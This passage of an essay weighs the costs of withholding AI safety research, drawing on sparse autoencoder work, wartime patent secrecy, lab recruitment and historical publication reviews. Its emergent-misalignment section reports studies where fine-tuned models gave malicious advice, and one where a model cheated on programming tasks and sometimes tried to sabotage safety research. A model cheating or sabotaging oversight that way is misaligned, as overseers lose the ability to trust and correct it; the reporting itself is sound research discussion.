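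In one of 1a3orn's examples, the early car improved through thousands of changes, many of which made it only slightly better. In another, PyTorch, the free software that many researchers use to build neural networks, became powerful because thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation, added options and rewrote parts of it. 1a3orn imagines an equally popular package for looking inside networks. A closed group could write the first version, but it would have too few users to find all the faults or learn which features matter.

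1a3orn accepts that interpretability tools would probably speed up capabilities, but would still prefer having them. Even if capabilities were six months further ahead five years from now than they would have been without any such tools, everyone would be able to look inside their models fairly easily. Christiano guessed that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. If so, the tools would have to be worth five years of the whole field's safety research to make up for those six months. They might be, if they allowed every developer to notice a dangerous model. 1a3orn's six months was only an illustration, and the effects of published safety work described so far are mostly much smaller.

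Delaying publication harms some kinds of safety work more than others. A theorist trying to define what a goal is may lose little by waiting a year to publish. A team building a tool needs users from the start, because without them it may not know whether the tool works.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders show what a large group of outside users can do for a tool, including finding where it fails. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites this activity as a combination of "features" from a long list, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable idea.

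Despite its strict rules, Conjecture helped start this work in the open. In December 2022, its researchers, including Beren Millidge, published an interim report on the method. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who were not at Conjecture, repeated and extended the experiments in public over the following months. In September 2023, they and three others reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the method worked on small language models. A few weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which described thousands of features in a very small model, including ones for DNA sequences and Arabic script.

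Other groups soon improved the method. The original training procedure made features look weaker than they were. In April 2024, a team at Google DeepMind published a design that largely fixed this and needed about half as many active features to describe a network's activity equally well. In June, OpenAI published a simpler way to control the number of active features and used it to find 16 million features in GPT-4. DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 trained autoencoders, so researchers who couldn't afford to train their own could use the method.

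Because so many people were using sparse autoencoders, researchers put them through harder tests. In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) compared ways of steering a model's answers and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives, including just asking the model in the prompt. The following month, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues) reported that they gave no consistent advantage in detecting whether a concept was present in a model's activity.

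DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 after trying to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A linear probe, about the simplest detector researchers can train, worked better than detectors built from autoencoder features, especially on kinds of requests missing from the training data. The team published these negative results and said it would give work on autoencoders lower priority.

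Researchers kept using sparse autoencoders but became clearer about what to use them for. In June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results mostly came from tasks where the researcher already knew what to look for, and that the tools might still help researchers who don't. DeepMind itself released a second Gemma Scope collection in December 2025.

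A closed group at Anthropic or DeepMind could probably have found many of the technical improvements alone. Both companies had skilled engineers and large models, and anyone who trained enough autoencoders would have noticed that the features looked too weak. But a closed group would have taken longer to learn that the whole approach was disappointing on practical tasks, because it would have had fewer rival methods for comparison, and people who have worked on a tool for two years have little wish to show that a simple probe beats it. DeepMind's team did test its favoured method honestly, so an inside group can do this, but outsiders had already published similar doubts by then. The team's report also gave every other team a reason to reconsider before spending another year on the same uses.

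### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Although the examples contained only code, the model afterwards sometimes praised violence, gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave people. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

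For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code without becoming malicious in general, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. But the researchers said they had no full explanation.

Other groups supplied parts of an explanation within months. In June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent far more consistently than earlier examples. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough for a student to study on modest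 equipment. In a companion paper, the same group identified a pattern of internal activity associated with the misalignment and showed that removing it made the models behave much better.

OpenAI published its own explanation, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the same month. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. One feature that had become more active was associated with morally dubious characters in the text the model first learned from. The model became more malicious when the researchers strengthened this feature and less so when they weakened it. They could also undo most of the damage by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. Sparse autoencoders still looked promising for finding unknown causes like this one after DeepMind's disappointing tests.

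In November 2025, Anthropic connected the effect to ordinary training. Its researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks like those the company actually uses. The model also became misaligned in other ways, and sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared.

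Betley's group could have done some of this without publishing. It had already tested several models, and it could have tried medical advice next. It could not have examined GPT-4o's internal activity, because OpenAI lets customers train the model but doesn't give them access to that activity. A private message to OpenAI might have prompted that study, so sharing the result with a small circle would have preserved part of the benefit. The group is less likely to have thought of contacting everyone else who turned out to have something to add.

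A release review would have had little reason to stop the paper for fear of accelerating AI progress, since a method for making a model malicious by accident doesn't make it more capable. The risk of misuse would have been a weak reason too, because someone who wants a malicious model can train it directly on malicious examples. But a rule that every doubtful project starts out secret could still have delayed the paper by some months, and the follow-up work would probably have started that much later.

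Both examples are unusually successful. Many papers attract almost no attention, and little is lost when one of those is withheld. Estimating the average loss would require comparing many withheld results with similar published ones, which nobody has done for safety research.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross makes that comparison for patents. He studied what happened after the US government ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the Second World War, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications in government records, and 6,353 of those had become patents by 1979. Officials from four agencies reviewed applications. One agency's recommendation was enough to make an invention secret, but all four had to agree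 to lift an order early. An official at the time described a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in force.

In November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders at once, so inventions from 1940 had usually been secret for years and those from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to separate the effect of secrecy from the importance of the inventions, since officials had chosen important ones for secrecy. He measured follow-up work by counting citations from later patents. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then checked whether the gap in citations changed with the length of secrecy.

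The table covers organisations and inventors that had no contract with the government's wartime research office. The middle column gives results for all secret patents, and the last column compares secret patents with similar ones that officials reviewed but left open.

| Year of application | Extra wait for the patent | Difference in the chance of any later citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
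| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 points |

Inventions kept secret for only a short time did somewhat better than the comparison group, as one would expect if officials had picked the important ones, but those kept secret for years did worse. The first and last rows differ by about 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points.

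Secrecy reduced follow-up work by outsiders, but it had no detectable effect on how often inventors cited their own earlier patents, so they apparently continued to build on their own work. The reduction appeared in patents that other people filed three or four years after the original application, then faded. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-up inventions. The work that should have come next arrived late or not at all, though nobody had permanently forgotten the ideas.

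Firms that had a large share of their applications made secret were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. The effect was strongest among small firms and lasted until at least 1960. It's unclear from patent records whether these firms stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents, though Gross thinks the pattern among small firms suggests they did less research.

Yet the policy seems to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents hardly appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped. A fair assessment would have to weigh the lost inventions against what the enemy failed to learn, and Gross doesn't put a value on either.

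Gross's results, published in *Management Science* in 2023, warrant caution even as history. He found no clear effect on citations when he included all the patents. The effect appears only among patents without wartime research contracts, which makes it less secure than if it appeared across all the data. The Patent Office also didn't require printed patents to list citations until 1947, so some early follow-up work is missing from the record.

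The comparison with AI safety is looser still. A secrecy order hid information, but it also stopped an inventor from obtaining a patent and usually from selling the invention. Those restrictions may have caused some of the loss in follow-up work. A safety paper rarely has a product attached, so withholding it might do less damage. It might also do more, because wartime industry had many firms working on similar problems and one of them could often find another route, while a field with a few hundred researchers may have nobody else working on the question.

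The study's finding about contractors may be the most useful one for a release reviewer. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to reliable people who needed it, such as military suppliers, and Gross found no loss of citations for their patents. Graded release may explain this result, but the contractors also had the government as a customer, which might explain it just as well.

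American industry could recover from a delay of two and a half years because the missing work mattered less by the 1950s. Safety researchers may not have that long. If powerful AI arrives three or four years after someone withholds a result, that falls within the period when follow-up work was missing in Gross's data.

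## What does withholding cost in recruitment, funding and reputation?

Withholding results can also make it harder for an organisation to recruit staff, raise money and keep people's trust. When researchers choose where to work and donors choose what to fund, they look partly at what a group has produced, and they can't give it credit for work they don't know about.

Publications matter most to people early in their careers. Someone without contacts in AI safety has few better ways to get noticed than writing a good paper, and academics need papers to win jobs and grants. A group's publications also help applicants judge it. Because MIRI kept so many of its ideas private, an applicant like Thomas Kwa had little way to check, before taking the job, whether Nate Soares saw dangers that others had missed.

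### How much pay scientists give up in order to publish

In 2004, the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them take part in open science. He used job offers to postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had received more than one.

Stern compared job offers made to the same person and found that jobs that were more scientific paid less, even when he left out academic posts. The result depended on comparing each person's own offers. Comparisons between people can hide the pay that scientists give up to publish, because abler scientists may earn more anyway. In an invented example, an outstanding biologist accepts $100,000 from a company that lets her publish, while a weaker one accepts $80,000 from a company that doesn't. Comparing their salaries suggests that companies pay extra for scientists who publish. But the outstanding biologist also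 turned down $115,000 from a company that forbids publishing, so she gave up $15,000 a year for the freedom to publish.

An average can hide large differences between people, however. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept a research job in industry, with imaginary employers that differed only in how much they let staff publish. Some scientists wanted a lot of extra money to give up publishing, others would have given it up for free, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden.

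Scientists who wanted to publish mainly to get better jobs asked for less compensation for not publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge, perhaps because money is a better substitute for a career advantage than for a contribution to science. More able scientists asked for more because they cared more about publishing. Sauermann and Roach concluded that a company could keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who don't mind, but might end up with less able staff.

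Both studies are about biologists, and the second recorded what people said they would accept, not which jobs they took. AI safety researchers may also have a different reason to publish. Someone who wants her work to make AI safer may accept secrecy without extra pay if she believes publication would be dangerous, but she will be less willing if she thinks the reviewer has exaggerated the danger. How much a release review hurts recruitment therefore depends partly on whether researchers find its decisions convincing.

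### Departures from DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, which was a chance to see how researchers respond to new limits. The alleged motive was commercial. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays the newspaper's description of a shift from DeepMind's long tradition of open research toward making money from AI.

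DeepMind has since found it harder to attract and keep researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of such hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder said the decline had coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

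Five current and former employees told Nolan about many other possible causes, including large cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. One former engineer said people who had joined a research lab before 2023 suddenly had to build products for Google.

The leavers' specialities partly fit the explanation that publication restrictions drove people away. The six-month embargo applied to some papers on generative AI, and over the previous year, specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of new arrivals. DeepMind was getting stronger in robotics and in machine learning for science. But rival companies also badly wanted language-model specialists, so the pattern could have appeared without an embargo.

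A quarter of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research, so freedom to publish probably wasn't what most of them were looking for. Anthropic does publish a good deal of safety research, though, so the move may have made sense for some who wanted to publish.

beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a December 2025 Wired report in which four anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope.

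Tom Cunningham was one of those who left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that he wrote in a farewell message that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that he had moved to METR.

In an earlier case, closer to safety research, Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 as the company was disbanding the AGI readiness team he had led. Fortune (2024) wrote that he was not the first person at OpenAI to run into problems over research they wanted to publish.

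The reported motives at DeepMind and in OpenAI's economics team were commercial advantage and the company's public image, not fear of capability acceleration. Some researchers still seem likely to leave an employer that limits what they can publish, but they may object less when they share the reviewer's reason. An alignment researcher who fears acceleration may be glad that someone is checking her work, while an economist who thinks her company is hiding bad news may feel she is helping to mislead the public.

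These reports come mostly from unhappy people. They leave out employees who accepted the rules and people who heard about the rules and never applied. A departure can also hurt the employer more than the field. Cunningham went to another organisation that studies AI's effects, so his research didn't have to end when he left OpenAI. The field loses more when a capable person gives up on safety research altogether or never hears of it.

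### Can published work bring new people into safety research?

In the 2023 discussion of whether to publish interpretability work, a researcher who taught at the University of Melbourne argued that alignment research could speed up enormously only by recruiting many existing academics and students. The researcher's department colleagues already published many papers that alignment researchers might call capabilities work. The researcher thought these colleagues could be persuaded to work on interpretability if it interested them or brought prestige, though they would prefer topics that also had other uses. The researcher still considered this progress, because they would publish something anyway.

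Another commenter had found that many experienced academics thought the goals of interpretability were too ambitious. Academics need to keep publishing papers that get cited, so they tend to avoid problems that look hopeless. Published successes could change their minds. A third commenter expected secrecy to make outsiders assume the worst about the field and to keep newcomers away, because they would see no community to join.

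The objection is that the same papers attract people who want to build stronger AI. One participant said that anyone trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would want to hire Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and pointed out that many machine learning courses use his work. Another replied that lecturers choose it because it is interesting and well presented, and that engineers learn more from advice about debugging and software libraries. They discussed a bet on whether engineers would name Olah's work among the ten most useful things to read. Surveying engineers would show whether they value the work, but not how many went into AI because of it.

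Neel Nanda wants interpretability to become a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and he thinks "do no harm" is an unrealistic standard for a field of that size. He cares more about what its members admire, and would be sad if researchers won status by making models more powerful instead of by understanding them. If he is right, the papers that established researchers praise may affect what newcomers work on as much as decisions about what to publish.

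The effect on capabilities also depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Suppose published papers attract ten people to interpretability, and three of them later leave to work on capabilities. Suppose also, as Paul Christiano guessed, that a safety researcher speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as someone working on them directly. The table shows the result for two kinds of recruit.

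| What the ten would otherwise have done | Change in safety researchers | Change in effort on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on capabilities | +7 | −6.3 people |
| Worked on mathematics unrelated to AI | +7 | +3.7 people |

Even for the mathematicians, the benefit seems to outweigh the harm under Charlie Steiner's rough count of 300 people in alignment and 300,000 in AI. Seven more people would enlarge alignment research by 2.3%, while the equivalent of 3.7 people would add only about 0.001% to AI research. If speeding up capabilities is ten times as bad as speeding up safety research by the same percentage is good, as Christiano also guessed, the benefit is still nearly 200 times the harm.

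This calculation treats people as interchangeable. It could be badly wrong if one of the three who left made a major advance in capabilities that nobody else was close to making. It also assumes that publication attracted the recruits. James Payor preferred workshops where the organisers choose the guests. MIRI helped run four-day workshops of this kind for mathematicians and computer scientists who might be interested in AI risk, and these led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere. Such workshops give a secretive organisation another way to meet promising people, but the organisers have to know whom to invite.

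### How donors judge work they can't read

Donors face much the same problem as job applicants, except that they can't learn more by joining. In 2019, a year after MIRI announced nondisclosure by default, a reviewer comparing AI safety charities for donors tried to weigh each group's output against its budget. This was hard to do for MIRI, which spent about $6 million that year but kept most of its new results private.

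The reviewer had some sympathy for the policy. If saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and no other group was clearly better suited than MIRI. The reviewer also didn't want researchers to publish too early because they needed money. But donors couldn't tell a group with dangerous discoveries from one that had found nothing, or one that merely enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets. They also couldn't rule out that a group was hiding something bad.

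MIRI had said that its progress in 2019 was slower than it expected, but the reviewer thought this revealed little about how well the research was going, because organisations differ widely in how optimistically they describe themselves. Donors could instead rely on the character of the people involved, but they would need to trust those people's morals completely. The reviewer didn't think MIRI met that standard, and thought many other organisations didn't either.

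A researcher whose work MIRI funded replied that donors could judge an organisation by its public work without expecting all its work to be public. The researcher compared secrecy to a charity's management costs, which do no direct good but may help the charity do more good overall. On this view, donors should ask whether the published work alone is worth the whole budget, and treat private work as a possible bonus.

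That rule protects donors from paying for imaginary results, but it can be harsh on an honest group. Suppose two groups each spend $6 million and produce 12 equally valuable results. One publishes all 12, for $500,000 each. The other publishes three, so its public results appear to cost $2 million each. A donor who counts only public work will underrate the second group fourfold. But if she credits it with nine results she can't see, she would have to give the same credit to a group that produced only three and falsely claimed nine more.

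Another commenter on the comparison felt less need for proof, didn't worry that MIRI would abuse its secrecy, and found its admission of slow progress more reassuring than a cheerful report would have been. But the commenter also relied on MIRI's annual reports and occasional published results to follow the research, and wanted it to write up a few clear results over the next few years. If participants were right that the logical induction paper changed Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI, even one strong paper can help a great deal.

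MIRI's accounts show no obvious penalty from the policy in its first year. Its spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019. It planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020 and had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges. However, nobody knows how much it would have raised if it had kept publishing. MIRI was almost 20 years old and had supporters who had read its earlier work. A new organisation that started out in secret would have no published work to show donors.

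During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, and argued that withholding most of its work might be reasonable when asking a few large donors for money but was a poor way to raise it from the public. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report how many hours they took, what general kind of work they involved and whether they were still running. Donors could then see roughly how much of the budget went to secret work, though not whether the work was any good.

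A MIRI employee answered that people overestimated the role of secrecy. MIRI had made its research private years earlier for fear of speeding up AI, but its reason for not publishing complete lists of outputs and spending was that it wanted to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. The employee accepted that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

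By then, MIRI had prioritised policy and public communication over technical research, and the employee's examples of recent work were a book and the output of an AI governance team. The commenter still assumed that MIRI was keeping most of its work private because of infohazards. An organisation's reputation for secrecy may outlast the policy that caused it, and people who remember the secrecy may use it to explain any gap in what the organisation reports.

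### Responsibility, concealment or marketing

When an organisation withholds something and cites safety, outsiders may believe it, suspect it of hiding a failure, or think it wants to make its work sound more powerful. Many people thought the last of these when OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019. An organisation can't easily disprove such suspicions without showing what it withheld.

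Conjecture published its infohazard policy partly to encourage others to adopt similar rules. It said many people had expressed support, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a forum post by a technical AI safety researcher and a second critic, criticised the policy. The two critics, who stayed anonymous for professional reasons, described the rules as fairly standard, like those of hedge funds or classified projects, and did not consider them evidence of good research.

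One of their complaints was about cognitive emulation, Conjecture's main research plan. Conjecture wanted to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in humanlike ways, so that people can follow how they reach their answers. The critics thought this was extremely ambitious and would take a huge amount of effort and talent, so whether it could work depended on details that Conjecture was withholding under its policy. They urged Conjecture to publish more technical detail unless it had a specific danger in mind, and in that case to let a few trusted researchers evaluate the plan. The policy already required Conjecture to consult trusted outsiders before making a private project public, but the critics wanted outsiders to assess the plan even if it stayed private.

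The critics also worried about power inside Conjecture. Connor Leahy was both chief executive and infohazard coordinator, so he was the only person who could see every project. Employees might not know about some projects, which would make it harder to question the company's strategy or notice if its work was making AI more dangerous. The critics weren't sure how serious this was, because they didn't know how much Conjecture kept from its staff. The same concern would apply to any organisation where one person sets the strategy and decides what to keep secret.

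The critics advised people not to work at Conjecture and thought it should not receive more funding until it addressed their concerns. Secrecy was only a small part of their case, which was mainly about the quality of Conjecture's published research and its leadership. They also thought Conjecture published weak exploratory work too quickly, so publishing more would not by itself have satisfied them. Readers had to take some of their claims about the company's conduct on trust because the sources had asked for confidentiality, just as the critics had to take Conjecture's plan on trust.

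The same critics blamed Leahy for being too open before he founded Conjecture. He had co-founded EleutherAI, a community research group that planned to build and release large language models so that more people could do safety research on them. In February 2022, the group announced GPT-NeoX-20B, which it believed was the largest model of its kind available to the public. The critics thought EleutherAI had produced little useful alignment research under Leahy and had helped bring about Stability AI, a company they expected to intensify competition. Several people, including Dan Hendrycks, had privately warned him that an open collective would be hard to control.

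Releasing a large model differs from publishing a safety paper because anyone can use the model immediately, but safety researchers can face similar blame for their papers. Christiano was still defending his work on human feedback years later, and people cited the H3 designers' thanks to Anthropic's interpretability researchers as a reason not to publish such work. Some alignment researchers already distrusted Anthropic's interpretability papers because the company also builds more capable models. A small safety group with a good reputation might have more to lose from one such paper.

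How much withholding hurts a group depends on whose opinion the group needs. If engineers use a published safety paper to design a better network, cautious alignment researchers may think less of its authors, while machine learning academics may think more of them. A nonprofit that gets its staff and donations from people who fear faster AI progress could lose more by publishing that paper than by keeping several others private. A group that recruits from universities has more reason to worry about having no published work.

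## What does the record of earlier publication reviews show?

Outsiders seldom learn what a withheld safety paper contained, so they can't check whether the reviewer was right to worry. Other fields offer better evidence because some of their withheld research later became public. Gross's study of wartime patents measured how secrecy affected follow-up work. Five other cases also show what the people who restricted the work expected to happen. They involve nuclear physics, cryptography, bird flu, botulinum toxin and an early language model.

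### Graphite and the German reactor

The strongest historical case for secrecy comes from a measurement that Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi made at Columbia University in the spring of 1940. In a nuclear reactor, splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a convenient candidate, but nobody had reliable figures for how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Anderson and Fermi found that it absorbs very few, so a graphite reactor might work.

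Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had feared nuclear weapons for years, wanted to keep the figure from Germany. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* that Fermi lost his temper and thought the suggestion absurd. But George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, decided against publishing the figure, and Fermi complied.

In January 1941, the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen concluded from their own measurement that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Germany gave up on graphite and tried to use heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart argues in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history, that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

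Szilard had tried to arrange a broader agreement to withhold results in 1939, when physicists were measuring how many neutrons each splitting atom releases. Several American and British physicists agreed to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because a news report wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the main discovery. In April, Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per atom, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. This is a precedent for Conjecture's worry that a publication can draw attention to an idea, although in this case it alerted Germany's enemies as well as Germany.

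Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, doubt that the secret figure mattered as much as Weart thought. They reanalysed the wartime measurements, which are in millibarns, where a higher number means more neutrons lost. Bothe got 9.2 for his graphite and 7.5 for the carbon in it. The modern values are about 7.7 for that graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. Bothe therefore greatly overestimated the loss from carbon, but he was right that German graphite was a poor moderator.

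The main problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. By Park and colleagues' corrected figures, impurities in the German graphite had the same effect as 6.6 parts per million of boron. The figure was 3.4 for the least pure American graphite in Fermi's experiments and 1.4 for the graphite that an American company later made for the first reactor. The company used an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany was short of coke of any kind and needed it to make steel.

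German scientists also discovered part of their mistake. Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged this but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The American figure would not have been entirely new to them either, because Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3.0 for carbon in 1939, the same value Anderson and Fermi measured. Park and colleagues think the Americans got such a low value from commercial graphite only because of errors in their experiment.

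Publication could still have helped Germany. If Bothe had read that Fermi measured 3.0, he might have suspected impurities sooner, and the army might have looked for better graphite while it was still interested in the project. But German physicists would have needed many tons of that graphite, which their country had trouble producing. Germany may have lost time and confidence because of the secrecy, but it probably wouldn't have built a reactor even if Fermi's result had been published.

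Secrecy hurt the Allies too. Joliot's colleagues fled to Britain, where scientists followed their preference for heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Weart notes that Anderson and Fermi's result could have changed their minds. In January 1941, Fermi and Bothe both burned graphite to measure the impurities left in the ash, and each found that these absorbed far too few neutrons to explain his results. Szilard and Hanle separately guessed that boron had escaped as vapour. Open publication might have helped the Allies solve the puzzle sooner, but it might have helped Germany do so as well.

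By then, the Americans had a formal review. In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones among a limited group. He planned to publish the sensitive papers later with their original dates. A journal had just shown the need for such a committee by printing a paper that described the first step in making plutonium. Weart says the paper's two authors had not noticed the connection with fission.

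### Cryptography papers and the NSA

Breit's committee worked in wartime and dealt with one subject for a few years. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones, has reviewed cryptography papers for much longer. It dominated American research on codes until the 1970s, when university researchers made several major advances, including public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

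In 1977, an NSA employee warned a professional society that presenting cryptography papers at a conference might violate arms export law. The NSA's director said the employee had acted on his own. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* describes how Martin Hellman, one of the researchers, asked Stanford's lawyers for advice. The conference went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend them if necessary. The government also placed secrecy orders on two inventions, including an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, then lifted both orders in 1978 after protests.

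Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, writes that the government feared published papers could lead foreign countries to adopt codes that the NSA couldn't break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn how to attack American ones. Some American equipment had been in use since shortly after the Second World War, so a single paper could do damage for decades.

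A study group that included the NSA's general counsel proposed a voluntary review, which was running by 1982. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. If they disagreed with the NSA's objections, they could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to follow the advice. Davida, the study group's only dissenter, argued that reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes. He also feared that the system would become compulsory.

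The NSA objected to very little. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and considered two sensitive, and everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. In 1989 it said it approved about 93% of submissions. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the review was still running, that the NSA had requested only a few changes, and that the process did not seem to have discouraged academic research in any lasting way. The NSA cleared nearly everything it saw, despite its strong interest in secrecy and the reason that unequal blame gives reviewers to object too often. Its approval rate may have been high because its advice wasn't binding, or because authors didn't send their most sensitive work.

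The approval rate may also not reflect some of the pressure on authors. In 1989, Xerox decided not to publish a paper by one of its scientists, Ralph Merkle, on fast, cheap encryption. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that Xerox executives said the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that they not publish it, while the NSA said it had no record of a review. John Gilmore, a computer consultant, obtained a copy and sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites. Gilmore (1989) claimed in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Xerox denied that NSA pressure had influenced its decision. If Gilmore was right, the formally voluntary review was much less voluntary in practice, because Xerox stood to lose the NSA's business.

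It's hard to say whether the NSA's fears came true, because any intelligence it lost would be secret. Its worst fear was that a "blockbuster" paper would get through the review and do serious damage, and low rates of objection are weak evidence about such a rare event. But Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the agency during the dispute, later thought he should have worried less about the university work. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would instead have been interested in how quickly researchers could make their systems available.

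The account of Inman's change of mind is one person's recollection, but it fits Wallerstein's earlier argument, made in 1982, that too much secrecy about codes could make the country less secure. Businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage. AI safety research raises the same problem, because the withheld work may be part of the defence.

### Bird flu that spreads between ferrets

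In 2011, two laboratories altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused, recommended removing important details from both laboratories' papers.

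CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the virus. Its advice wasn't binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it. The journals *Nature* and *Science* held the papers back.

The researchers then supplied more data, and the board met again in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. According to NIH, the board had considered the clearer manuscripts, the views of flu experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information. The board still saw some risk of misuse. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's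 in June, and there has been no public report of anyone using either paper to cause harm.

The reversal shows that the board's first forecast depended partly on how the authors had explained their work and whom the board had consulted. Some of the five or six months' delay might have been avoided if the board had asked for clarification and expert advice before its first recommendation. The reversal doesn't prove that the board was wrong in December, because in March it knew more and voted on different manuscripts. Better evidence also reduced the disagreement without ending it, since the six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper had the new information too.

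### A toxin without its gene sequence

In 2013, researchers in California reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. It would have been the first new type in more than 40 years. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence. CIDRAP later explained that they worried someone might use it to make the toxin before anyone had developed an effective antitoxin.

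Other laboratories could test the claim behind this fear. In 2015, researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin reported in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling types A and F, based on a comparison of its gene with known ones. Existing antitoxin for type A neutralised it.

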